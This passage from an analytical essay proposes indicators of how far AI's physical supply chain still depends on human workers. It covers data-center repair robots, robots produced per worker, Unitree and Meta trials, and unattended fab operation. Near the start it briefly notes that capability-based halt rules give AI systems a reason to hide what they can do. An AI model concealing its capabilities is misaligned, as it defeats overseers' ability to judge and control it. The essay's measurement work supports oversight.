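4. Is it hard to game? If a government restricted AI once an indicator reached some level, companies might keep a few unnecessary workers around to stay below it. Mohseni warns of a similar problem with rules that halt AI on the basis of capability alone, which give every capable system a reason to hide what it can do. A company trying to impress investors would have the opposite incentive, and might count teleoperated robots as automation.
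5. Is there a threshold that means something? Adequacy is one such threshold, and another is the point at which run-on time overtakes replacement time. It's much less clear what would change when machines did half of all tasks.

An indicator that does badly on one of these questions may still be useful, particularly if another indicator is strong where it is weak. But an indicator unrelated to removal loss measures something else, however easy it is to observe.

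### A precedent from economics

Economists already publish tests for a related event, an economic singularity, in which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus set the threshold at growth above 20% a year. He built a model in which computing equipment could readily replace labor, worked out how economic statistics would change as a singularity approached, and compared these predictions with US data.

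Two of Nordhaus's six tests were weakly positive. Owners of capital were receiving a rising share of national income, and computers, software and similar assets made up a rising share of capital. Neither productivity growth nor the amount of capital per unit of output was accelerating. He found no broad sign that official figures were missing a productivity boom, and the evidence on how easily capital can replace labor was ambiguous. In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%. At the recent rate of increase, a little under half a percentage point a year, capital's share would reach that level around 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

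Nordhaus's tests are useful because they fixed in advance what would count as evidence and, for capital's share, gave a threshold and a reason for it. Anyone can repeat them with newer data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) does something close to this every month. It keeps three of the tests, those for productivity and the two rising shares. The lab dropped two others because timely estimates are hard to get, and a third, capital per unit of output, because the ratio might eventually fall as machines became more productive. It added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12 US data series.

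The lab also applies a fixed rule to each series. It simulates the values one might expect after 2019 if the earlier trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of an economic transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. Because the simulations hold the trend flat, a series can score as strong evidence just by continuing to rise as it did before. This appears to have happened with both strong readings in the July 2026 update, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in fixed assets. The lab describes each as continuing a historical upward trend.

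Four other series showed mild evidence of transformation in July, and six were neutral. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had counted three mild and seven neutral for May, before real interest rates moved from neutral to mild. The lab saw no decisive evidence in either update.

The results of these tests would probably change too late to warn of a loss of physical leverage. The lab deliberately tracks direct economic effects rather than more speculative leading indicators. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links, when people would have little work left to withhold. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in US business, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The Stanford series also cover only the US, so they might barely change if a fab in Taiwan began running without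 people.

Another problem with productivity figures is that they can rise a great deal while people are still needed. In an example from Nordhaus, labor productivity doubles when an airplane goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. Only the second change removes the need for a pilot, which is what matters for leverage. Productivity can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on overall US productivity growth was still small despite the boom in data-center construction, and that the recent pickup in growth probably had older causes.

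One of the Stanford measures is much more relevant to physical leverage. It estimates the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. If this share reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human labor anywhere in the chain. So far the share is flat or falling slightly, which fits the view that chipmaking still needs many people.

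But this measure is still based on pay, which can be a poor guide to dependence. Suppose machines did everything in a trillion-dollar chip industry except repairs, which were done by a hundred engineers earning $1 million a year each. Labor would receive 0.01% of the industry's revenue, so capital's share would look close to 100%, but the fabs would still stop if the engineers left. Capital's share can also rise without machines replacing anyone. Carollo and colleagues report that data-center construction has pushed up the price of memory chips, and if wages don't keep pace, the extra money goes to the chipmakers' owners.

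## Robots' share of data-center technician work

Pay is a poor guide to how much data centers depend on human technicians, but repair records could help. If operators recorded whether a person or a robot closed each repair ticket, they could work out how much of the technicians' work robots do.

The indicator is the share of repair jobs that robots finish with no person touching the equipment or steering the robot from a distance. Each job counts in proportion to the labor hours it would have taken a technician:

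share = technician hours for jobs that robots finished alone / technician hours for all repair jobs.

Counting hours matters because robots will probably learn the short jobs first. Here is an invented month at a large site:

| Repair | Jobs | Technician hours per job | Jobs robots finished alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseat a transceiver | 600 | 0.25 | 540 |
| Clean a transceiver and fiber | 200 | 1 | 100 |
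| Replace a transceiver | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Replace a cable | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Replace a switch | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Robots finished 660 of the 960 jobs, or 69%. But those jobs would have taken technicians only 255 of the month's 800 hours, so the indicator is 32%.

### What counts as a robot's repair

A robot should get no credit for a job that a person has to finish. Microsoft's prototype cleaning robot, for instance, calls for human help when it can't confirm that a fiber is clean. A robot should also lose credit for a repair that doesn't last. Hong and colleagues describe a routine in which technicians move on to the next step if a link fails again within a set period. An operator could use the same period to decide when a returning fault cancels a robot's credit.

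Preventive work could distort the share more. Technicians do little of it now, partly because touching one cable can disturb its neighbors. Hong and colleagues suggest that robots could use quiet periods to reseat every transceiver on a switch where several links have already needed it. That might well be good maintenance, but 5,000 extra reseatings in the hypothetical month would add 1,250 hours to both the numerator and the denominator, raising the share from 32% to 73% even if the site still needed people for all the same jobs. The indicator should therefore cover only repairs that a fault made necessary.

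Robots also break down, so today's data-center technicians could easily become robot technicians, which Hong and colleagues want to avoid. The total should include the hours people spend repairing robots, counted as human work. Operators would also need to record how long each type of job takes a technician in a base year and keep using those figures, because nobody will know how long a job takes a person once technicians have stopped doing it.

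Other measures are easier but worse. One is the number of robots installed. Fortune (2026) reported that robot dogs now patrol large data centers, and a robot dog that looks for intruders would add to this count without repairing anything. Another is the number of jobs in which a robot helped. This would include jobs that still need a technician, such as when a technician uses Microsoft's cleaning robot as a stand-alone tool and plugs in each transceiver by hand.

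Outsiders might be able to estimate the number of technicians per megawatt from job listings and power permits, but this ratio can fall even when a site needs its technicians as much as ever. For example, if a site with 100 technicians and 100 megawatts of equipment replaces its servers with the same number of new ones that each draw twice as much power, it will have 100 technicians for 200 megawatts, half the earlier ratio.

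### Microsoft's automation levels

In 2024 Hong and colleagues adapted the levels of automation for self-driving cars to data-center maintenance. At Level 0, technicians do everything by hand. At Level 1, they operate devices that help them. At Level 2, robots do specialised tasks under supervision or by teleoperation. At Level 3, robots complete whole tasks with limited supervision, and at Level 4 they do every repair in the data center without supervision.

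The team placed its work between Levels 2 and 3, but said that even the basic robotics for Levels 1 and 2 was hard. It expected the later levels to be easier to reach once Level 2 was working. Lee would presumably disagree, since he expects people to keep doing the last few percent of many jobs for a very long time.

These levels are an imperfect measure of leverage. Level 2 includes both robots that a person steers and robots that work while a person watches. If the people left, the steered robots would stop at once, but the watched ones might carry on, perhaps with more accidents. A site can also be at Level 3 for reseating transceivers and at Level 0 for everything else.

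Hong and colleagues expect that at Level 4, engineers would no longer design data centers around people and would aim for density and energy efficiency instead. If the racks stood too close together for anyone to walk between them, technicians couldn't take the work back even if the robots failed.

### What robots can do in a network repair

Of the steps in a network repair, from reseating a transceiver to replacing a switch, robots have made most progress on the early ones.

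The hard part of reseating a transceiver is getting past the cables. One switch can hold 96 transceivers, and a rack may contain hundreds of fragile, overlapping fibers. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues) describes tests of a Microsoft robot with two cameras and a gripper. Its software finds five points on the transceiver's pull tab, builds a three-dimensional model of the nearby cables and searches for the shortest usable path. The robot can push cables aside, whereas most planning software would treat every cable as an obstacle to avoid. It can't push them upwards, because the gripper might then close on the wrong cable.

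The planning software succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes, and the real robot reseated the transceiver in 25 of 30 trials. Most of the robot's failures happened at the edges of the switch, where the cables bunch together, and if it fails at a port for that reason, it will probably fail there again. Allowing four attempts at each job would therefore probably not bring the failure rate below one in a thousand, as it would if the failures were independent. The trials also used a single row of cables, and Sarantopoulos and colleagues left denser racks for later work.

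A robot may already be better than a person at part of the cleaning job. Microsoft's prototype separates the fiber from the transceiver, inspects both, cleans whatever fails the inspection and puts them back together. The whole process takes a few minutes when the reseating robot does the unplugging. The prototype inspects eight fiber cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person can.

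A group at the chipmaker Analog Devices had more trouble with general-purpose equipment. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) had a two-fingered robot arm unplug a fiber connector, press it against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The arm learned each stage from about 100 teleoperated demonstrations. At the easiest setting, with no other cables on the board, the best version got the connector back into its port in only 26 to 31 of 48 attempts. He and colleagues report a score of 76%, but that combines grasping and insertion (73 successes out of 96, of which 42 to 47 were grasps). The arm also began to fail when a red block was removed from the background. Cropping the camera images avoided the problem, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying weakness remains.

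Microsoft has since used robots to replace connectors. *CRAFT*, a page about its data-center robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 AI system, using force feedback to find each port. A separate two-armed robot handles crowded cables. One arm slides a chopstick-like tool between the cables to open a gap, and the other pushes a transceiver into the port. Microsoft describes the results as successful but gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell whether these robots are more reliable than the one that succeeded in 25 of 30 trials.

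Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* now lists fiber installation among its robots' tasks, but again reports no results. To replace a cable, a robot may have to thread new fiber along a row of racks, which is much harder than plugging it in. Operators might avoid some of that threading by laying spare fibers in advance and having a robot connect one when another fails. Nokia Bell Labs has demonstrated a mobile robot that can switch fibers and check the new path.

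SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms company, announced a rack without cables so that robots can install, remove and replace servers (SoftBank, 2025). The power, network and cooling connections join when the robot pushes a server into place. SENKO, which supplies the optical connectors, wrote that SoftBank would use the rack at an AI data center in Tomakomai, Hokkaido, due to open in fiscal 2026. If racks like this became common, robots' share of technician work could rise quickly at new sites, even if robots never got much better at handling loose cables.

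Robots don't need to be humanoid to do this work. Hong and colleagues doubt that a human shape, or even a hand-like gripper, suits most data-center tasks, because even technicians' fingers struggle to reach between the cables. A lull in humanoid shipments would therefore be weak evidence that technicians' jobs are safe from automation.

### Meta's trials

Meta is testing robots in working data centers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises a report by the magazine WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. At its campus in Altoona, Iowa, Meta has been testing two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics for network cabling since June 2025. At the Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, it is testing machines from ABB for reseating components. Techstrong IT describes them as four-wheeled robots with six-axis arms. Meta is also testing an arm from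 Kinova for turning servers off and on, and it has a much simpler device that presses the power button on a Mac Mini when it receives a remote command. The button press counts towards the indicator only if monitoring software, rather than a person, sends the command.

The Watney robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta's older robots, which move racks and track inventory, are in regular use at several sites, but the inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complain about the time robots spend charging, and they have to move some of the machines between buildings. Meta has also acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which is a serious gap because these are AI systems. Helen Oleynikova, the CEO of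 Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

The indicator is therefore probably close to zero at Meta, although nobody outside the company knows how many jobs the robots complete. A repair counts if the robot's supervisor only watches, but not if the supervisor has to free a snagged gripper, so Meta would need to log every intervention to get an accurate count.

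One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Techstrong IT notes that this isn't an official projection. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports it as a warning that robots could replace 80% of the human roles, which is a much stronger claim. If the affected roles made up a quarter of the technician hours at a site, a robot that removed 80% of their workload would raise robots' share of the work by only 20 percentage points. Still, the estimate suggests that a single skill takes up most of some technicians' day.

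Meta says publicly that "we need more workers, not fewer", and its spokesperson, Francis Brennan, cited a major shortage of skilled workers during an infrastructure boom. This and the worker's estimate could both be true. Meta's training programs are for electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers, many of whom will presumably build data centers rather than swap cables inside them. Growth in Meta's fleet could also hide the effect of automation. If robots removed 80% of the technician hours per server while the fleet grew fivefold, Meta would need as many technician hours as before.

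Other operators are also working on data-center robots. At a 2024 industry summit, a Google representative said the company was testing robots for data-center management, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026). Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft has a robotics team that eventually aims to create a "zero touch" data center. Neither company appears to publish how many repairs its robots complete.

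### Why the share must be split by type of fault

Suppose a data center has 10,000 servers, 5% of them fail each year, and robots can fix 90% of the failures. If the technicians left, 50 of the 500 failed servers would stay broken, and the site would lose 0.5% of its capacity in a year.

At the failure rates IBM saw in its AI clusters, a site whose robots fixed 90% of failures would lose about 2 to 6% of its servers in a year. It would keep at least 90% of them for roughly two to four years, rather than a few months. Both estimates assume that the robots kept working and the spare parts lasted.

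If the hall also has one cooling fault a year that only people can fix, it might run for a few days on its remaining cooling units before it had to shut down. If each server repair takes a technician two hours and the cooling repair takes eight, the year's work totals 1,008 hours, of which robots do 900, or 89%. If robots learned to fix every server, their share would rise to 99%, but the hall would still need people to repair the cooling before it shut down. Learning the cooling repair instead would let robots prevent the shutdown, but would raise their share by less than one percentage point.

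A formula for data centers in orbit gives such faults a more sensible weight. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates the average capacity lost over a year by adding up, for each type of fault,

faults per year × fraction of capacity affected × years until repair.

If the people have left, a fault that robots can't fix lasts for the rest of the year, or half a year on average. Losing the 50 servers then reduces the year's capacity by 50 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.25%. The cooling fault reduces it by 1 × 1 × 0.5, or 50%, ignoring the few days before the hall shuts down. So the cooling fault accounts for less than 1% of the technician hours but more than 99% of the lost capacity.

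Operators should report the robots' share of work separately for servers, network links, cooling and the site's own power equipment, and state how much capacity each type of fault can take offline. The grid that supplies the site needs its own indicator. Separate figures would make the present gap in cooling and power work obvious. The robots in the Microsoft and Meta trials work on servers and networks, and there is no report of one repairing a pump, a chiller or a switchboard.

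Software may be able to fix some cooling faults without a robot. In the Azure outage in Australia, better software might have restarted the cooling units. An operator that improved its software this way would depend less on its staff, but robots' share of technician work would hardly change, because there would be fewer repair jobs to count.

### Data centers that hardly need repairs

The same difficulty arises wherever an operator designs a site to need few repairs. If a sealed data center has no repairs in a year, the robots' share is undefined. If it has one and a person does it, the share is 0%, the same as at a site where technicians work around the clock.

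One such design leaves failed servers where they are and relies on spares. If 5% of servers fail each year, a site that started with about 29% more servers than it needed could run at full capacity for five years without repairing any. At 2% a month, the lower of IBM's rates, it would have to start with about 3.4 times as many servers as it needed, which would be far too expensive. Hong and colleagues similarly consider it impractical, in both cost and energy, to provide a spare for every network link in a GPU cluster or a spare memory module for every GPU. So for now this approach seems better suited to ordinary cloud servers than to AI clusters.

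Sealing a site might reduce the number of failures, since technicians cause some of them by moving cables and jostling nearby equipment. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a sealed container of servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, where no technician could reach them. If sealing cut failures from 5% to 1% a year, 5% more servers than needed would be enough for five years. After that, people would still have to raise the container and build its replacement. The operator would therefore depend on ships' crews and factory workers instead of technicians, and their absence would take years rather than weeks to matter. This change would show up in run-on time but not in the robots' share of technician work.

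Orbital data centers, which so far exist mainly as proposals, would have nobody on board, so robots would do close to 100% of the technician work unless people steered them from the ground. Turyshev models a one-megawatt cluster with ten active nodes and one in reserve. Robots would carry out 393 to 419 standard operations a year, which would take them 560 to 700 hours. About 70 of these operations would deal with failed or worn-out parts, and the rest would be planned replacements, many of them to keep the hardware up to date.

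But the cluster would also need 5 to 9 tonnes of deliveries a year, and Turyshev sizes its stock of spares assuming that new ones arrive within six months. If the launches stopped, the robots could skip upgrades and use those parts for repairs. That might keep the cluster running well beyond six months, but not indefinitely, because the parts would eventually run out. Robots could therefore do 100% of the technician work at a site that still depends completely on people elsewhere.

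The model also gives a rough idea of how reliable repair robots would have to be if no technician were nearby. Turyshev wants no more than about one operation in a thousand to need outside help after the robots have retried it. At 400 operations a year, a one-megawatt cluster would then need help about once every two and a half years. A gigawatt of such clusters would need help 400 times a year, so the target for large installations is closer to one in ten thousand. Microsoft's reseating robot failed in five of its 30 trials, or about one in six. That is far above either target, although the comparison is a little unfair because the trials were single attempts on equipment designed for human hands.

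### How well the indicator does on the five questions

Robots' share of technician work tracks removal loss fairly well inside a data center, but only if operators break the share down by type of fault. For sites that need few repairs, operators also need to estimate run-on time. They could check both figures by keeping people out of a data hall for a month, with technicians on call outside, and recording which faults the robots failed to fix.

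Outsiders can't currently observe the share because operators hold the repair tickets. Much of what is publicly known about Meta's trials comes from workers who spoke to a journalist. A regulator could demand the figures, as regulators in other industries do with accident reports. Without them, the best public clue may be the design of new equipment. Designs can become public early, as when SoftBank announced its cable-less rack before the data center due to use it had opened. A hall with no room for people to walk between the racks would be hard to explain unless robots did the work there.

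Robots' share of technician work would probably rise earlier in data centers than in the rest of the supply chain because data centers, unlike most mines, are indoors and orderly and have owners with money and robotics teams. A high share would therefore be a warning while people still had leverage elsewhere. But it might not give much warning about the data centers themselves, because a company could install robot-friendly racks throughout its next generation of buildings and go from a low share to a high one in a few years.

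Companies could inflate the robots' share by counting preventive reseatings as repairs, or lower it by having a technician press the last button on every job. Auditors could catch some of this by comparing the tickets with hall entry records and the robots' control logs.

A more defensible threshold than any particular percentage is the point at which robots can fix every kind of fault that would stop a data hall before replacement technicians could arrive. In the cooling-fault example, a site could pass that point with robots doing less than 1% of technician hours, or fall short of it with robots doing 99%.

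## Robots produced per worker in robot manufacturing

A data center owner can replace striking technicians with robots only if somebody can supply them. The second indicator is therefore the number of robots made in a year divided by the number of people whose work goes into making them. If few people can make many robots, production can grow without much hiring, and employers can more quickly replace workers who leave.

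Suppose 50,000 technicians refuse to work, one robot can do the job of one technician, and robot makers and their suppliers employ 5,000 people. At 2 robots per worker per year, they make 10,000 robots a year, so replacing the technicians takes five years. At 20 per worker, it takes six months. Total output also matters, because a workshop where two people build 200 robots a year makes 100 per worker but would need 250 years to replace all the technicians.

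The 5,000 people who make the robots could also join the strike. As output per worker rises, fewer people need to agree to cut off the supply of robots, so the people still working in robot factories may gain leverage while technicians lose it. The factory workers would lose that leverage if robots could make robots without human help. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) tentatively estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year.

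### Whose work counts

A factory that makes 10,000 robots a year with 1,000 workers produces 10 robots per worker. If its suppliers employ another 9,000 people to make the motors, gears and circuit boards for those robots, the figure for the whole supply chain is 1. If the factory then outsources its wiring work and 500 jobs move to a supplier, the factory's own figure doubles to 20, but the supply chain figure stays at 1 because the same 10,000 people are making the same number of robots.

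A robot maker is unlikely to know how many people work for its suppliers' suppliers, but economists can estimate this from input-output tables, which national statistics offices publish and which show how much each industry buys from every other. For example, an invented robot industry needs 2 workers of its own for every $1 million of robots it sells, and buys $400,000 of parts. The parts industry needs 6 workers per $1 million of sales, which adds 2.4 workers. The parts industry also buys $300,000 of metal per $1 million of sales, and the metal industry needs 3 workers per $1 million, which adds another 0.36. The metal industry in turn buys $100,000 of parts per $1 million of sales, which requires more parts workers and more metal, but each round adds fewer workers than the one before. The total is about 4.85 workers. If $1 million buys 20 robots, that is 10 robots per worker in the robot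 industry and about 4 per worker across the whole supply chain.

Economists can add up all the rounds at once. If **l** lists the workers each industry needs per dollar of sales, and **A** lists what each industry buys from the others per dollar of sales, the total labor behind a dollar of each industry's product is

**l**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹,

where **I** is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

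The total leaves out the people who built the robot factory and its machine tools, because standard tables treat a new factory as an investment rather than a purchase from suppliers. An economist can add their work back by spreading it over the factory's lifetime. The industry categories are also broad, so a humanoid may share one with pumps and packaging machines, which probably take different amounts of labor to make. Because parts cross borders, the calculation also needs tables that link many countries.

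### What robot makers report

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation, an industry body, forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. Chinese makers installed 195,000 robots in China in 2025, nearly a third of the world total, so much of any leverage over the supply of industrial robots is in China.

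These figures count robots but not the people who made them. Company headcounts are a poor substitute because many firms that make industrial robot arms also make other things. Fanuc, for example, sells both robots and controllers for machine tools.

Robot density, a widely quoted and similar-sounding statistic, is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152, with South Korea highest at 1,066. Robot density measures the use of robots in factories of every kind, not the output of workers who make robots, so a country could have a very high density and import every robot.

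Even the number of humanoid robots is uncertain. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that 16,000 humanoids were made that year. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) notes that the federation leaves out consumer and military models. The minimum height would also exclude the G1, a popular 132 cm humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree.

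Unitree is the one humanoid maker for which robots produced per worker can be roughly estimated. It made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500 of them to customers, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Jaipuria, a partner at the venture capital firm Wing, puts Unitree's workforce at 480, including about 175 in research and development. Dividing 6,500 by 480 gives about 14 humanoids per employee.

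But Unitree's staff also make robot dogs. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the company sold 33,294 of them from 2023 to 2025, or about 11,000 a year. Including them raises the score to about 37 robots per employee. The factory could keep making existing models for some time without its researchers, so one could also leave them out, which raises the score to about 58.

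Counting suppliers' workers lowers the score. The company's prospectus, 宇树科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), gives revenue of 1.7 billion yuan for 2025 and a gross margin of about 60%, so the products cost roughly 680 million yuan to make. If 600 million yuan of that went to suppliers, and each 200,000 yuan (roughly what the Chinese economy produces per worker in a year) paid for one person's work for a year, the suppliers' share would represent about 3,000 people and the score would fall to about 5. This is a crude estimate, but it shows that the choice of denominator can change the result by a factor of ten. Unitree also depends less on suppliers than many manufacturers would. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* reports that it makes its own motors, reducers, encoders and robot hands. A rival that bought all of these would look more productive per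 employee without needing any less labor overall.

Each robot may be taking less labor to make. 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, reports that the unit costs of Unitree's main products have been falling, which the company attributes to cheaper production and purchasing. However, part of the fall in humanoid costs came from selling the smaller G1 in place of the full-size H1, and the G1 may also be able to do less.

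AgiBot, another Chinese company, is now making humanoids in larger numbers. It shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and had produced 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Both figures come from the company and count robots already built, but they can't be converted to robots per worker without a matching headcount. *Unitree Going Public*, by chinatechbite, puts total production of Unitree's G1 at more than 10,000.

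The much larger numbers in circulation are plans or forecasts. Unitree aims to make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 robot dogs a year within about five years, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. An English translation of a draft prospectus, posted by saranormous (2026), describes a planned factory with automated assembly lines and warehouses. At 37 robots per employee, Unitree would need more than 5,000 employees to reach its target. Reaching it with 2,000 would mean 95 robots per employee, which would be real evidence of automation unless the company had moved jobs to its suppliers. Bank of America forecasts that manufacturers will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, Reuters reports. Counterpoint Research counted about 38,000 in the first nine months, so manufacturers would have to ship more than 50,000 in the last three to meet that forecast.

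### Counting hours of work instead of robots

A robot that breaks every week replaces much less human labor than one that runs for years. A better version of the indicator therefore compares the work a robot does over its life with the human work it takes to make the robot and keep it going:

useful hours per worker-hour = (hours worked over its life × speed relative to a person) / (worker-hours to make it + worker-hours to repair, supervise and steer it).

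Two hypothetical robots both work at human speed. The fragile one breaks down about 50 times a year, and each repair takes a person 10 hours.

| | Durable robot | Fragile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Working life | 5 years | 1 year |
| Hours worked per year | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Worker-hours to make it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worker-hours of repair per year | 100 | 500 |
| Useful hours per worker-hour | 16.7 | 1.7 |

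If a full-time worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, both supply chains make 2 robots per worker, but the durable robot provides ten times as much work per hour of human labor. If the fragile robot worked at half human speed, its score would be 0.8, and it would take more labor from people than it supplied. The durable robot would also score below 1 if a person had to steer it the whole time, because the operator's 25,000 hours would go into the denominator.

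The federation says in a release carried by LiveNews.co.nz that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need teleoperation, and it lists high maintenance costs among the obstacles to wider use. Figures for how long humanoids last under daily work are much harder to find than shipment figures.

How much robots' fragility adds to people's leverage depends on who does the repairs. If 10 million robots each needed a 10-hour repair every week, the work would occupy 2.5 million people on 40-hour weeks, and those people could refuse to do it. But if the robots could repair one another at human speed, and each worked 50 hours a week, repairs would take up a fifth of their time. The fleet would be inefficient and use a lot of spare parts, but it would no longer need human repairers. Lee says that if AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could keep repairing or replacing them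 even if they broke down every week. He thinks the real number is far higher, which is why he cares about durability.

### Whether humanoids are the sign to watch

Cotra and Lee ended their debate by naming what they would watch over the next two or three years. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, and especially how cheap and repairable they are. He expects specialised robots to leave the last few percent of a job to people, and he calls humanoids a canary in the coal mine because they could in principle do that remaining work. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were still essential.

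He thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. So a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest to him that he was wrong about the timeline.

Cotra agrees that humanoids matter, but she would count automation by any kind of machine. If machines weren't taking over more of the work of making chips and power, she would think progress was slower than she had forecast. For humanoids, she wants separate graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how fast factories are making the robots. She also asks whether anybody could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall as manufacturers gain experience. If not, the missing piece is knowledge, and a production trend is little help in predicting when it will arrive. The debate's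 moderator raised a worry he attributed to Rodney Brooks, that robots lack the touch sensors needed to collect the right training data. The moderator also relayed the reply that other sensors might make up for this, as lidar and radar do for the cameras on self-driving cars.

Cotra and Lee also differ on how far to trust trends. Cotra asked whether, once everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough, people could reasonably extrapolate a yearly doubling of production, as they do for solar panels. Lee accepted that costs fall fairly predictably as production grows. He doubted that reliability improves as predictably, because Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years ago and nobody could tell how long the rest would take.

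Humanoids have quickly become more numerous and less expensive. Lee imagined a prototype that cost perhaps a million dollars, whereas Yicai Global gives starting prices of about $12,000 for Unitree's G1 and $4,300 for its R1 Air. But eWeek reports that research and education accounted for 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, and industrial uses for only about 9%. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reported in October that the company's robots were still mainly used for shows and research, and had not reached production lines on a large scale. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers are running trials with at most a few dozen robots per plant. Unitree's prospectus warns that short-term demand, such as for rented robots, could cool and set off a price war. The total number of humanoids could therefore rise or fall a great deal for reasons unrelated to leverage,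 so the number doing physical work without an operator would be a much better early warning.

Cotra's broader measure seems safer, because SoftBank's cable-less rack could remove technicians' work without humanoids, and a signpost limited to humanoids would not reflect that. Forethought expects self-reproducing machinery to consist of whole sets of factories making parts for one another. Many of the machines might be humanoid at first, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but other shapes would probably prove more efficient. Lee's canary is still useful for the odd jobs that specialised machines leave undone, so it would make sense to count the useful hours of all robots and report humanoids separately. Neither count would cover the other route Cotra considers possible, in which very capable AI skips today's robots and develops tiny or partly biological machines.

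### What the ratio can warn of

Robots produced per worker is a poor guide to removal loss because, like other productivity figures, it can rise a great deal while production still depends on the few people left. It is more relevant to replacement time, since it affects how quickly robot makers could supply substitutes for workers in other industries.

Robots produced per worker should give some warning before robots replace miners or line crews, because somebody has to make the robots first. The main exception would be a sudden improvement in software, which Cotra suspects limits humanoids more than their bodies do. If she is right, a software update could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful within weeks without changing the number produced per worker. Useful hours per worker-hour would rise, but only after the robots had started work.

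Outsiders can calculate the simplest version of the ratio from the reports of listed companies, which often publish both output and headcount. This version is also the easiest to distort, because a company can raise its ratio by moving staff to contractors or by making smaller, simpler robots. Counting workers across the whole supply chain would include the contractors, but it relies on input-output tables, which tend to come out years late. Counting the useful hours robots work, instead of the number of robots, would adjust for simpler machines, but it requires repair records that makers and their customers have little reason to share. Robot rental firms might be a good source for these records, since they presumably know which models often break down.

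A score of 1 useful hour per worker-hour is a natural first threshold, because below it robots take more labor to make than they provide. Even above it, people's leverage depends on whether replacement time is shorter than run-on time. In the 50,000-technician example, if data centers could run unattended for 60 days, the 5,000 workers making robots would each have to make about 61 per year to supply the replacements in time.

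## Unattended operating hours in chip fabs and power plants

The 60 days in that example is invented, because there is little public evidence on how long any part of AI's supply chain would keep running without its workers. The third indicator would provide some of that evidence for fabs and power plants. It is the longest period a site has maintained a stated share of its normal output with nobody inside and nobody operating it remotely.

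Suppose a chipmaker sends everyone home from a fab, and output is still at 85% of normal when they return 72 hours later. The fab's record is 72 hours at 85%. Its run-on time at that level is at least 72 hours and could be much longer, because the company ended the run before output fell further.

A fab's unattended run should get credit only for wafers that turn out to work. Machines can drift out of adjustment without stopping, and some of the resulting defects show up only in electrical tests weeks later. People elsewhere may watch the site's data, but the run ends as soon as one of them restarts a machine or changes a setting, or a driver comes in to connect a tanker of chemicals.

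### Lights-out factories

Chip companies already advertise lights-out operation, in which there are no workers on the factory floor, so the factory could in principle run in the dark. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering asked people in the industry what this means in practice. Mark da Silva, who leads work on smart manufacturing at the trade association SEMI, thought the traditional idea unrealistic and preferred to define a fully automated factory as "a facility that can run without intervention for a period of time". Won Lee, a vice president at the chip-packaging company Amkor, pointed out that when the floor is empty, people may still oversee the control systems, maintain the equipment, check quality and manage inventory.

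Da Silva's definition is close to the indicator, but it doesn't specify how long a factory must run unattended, so both an hour and a year would qualify.

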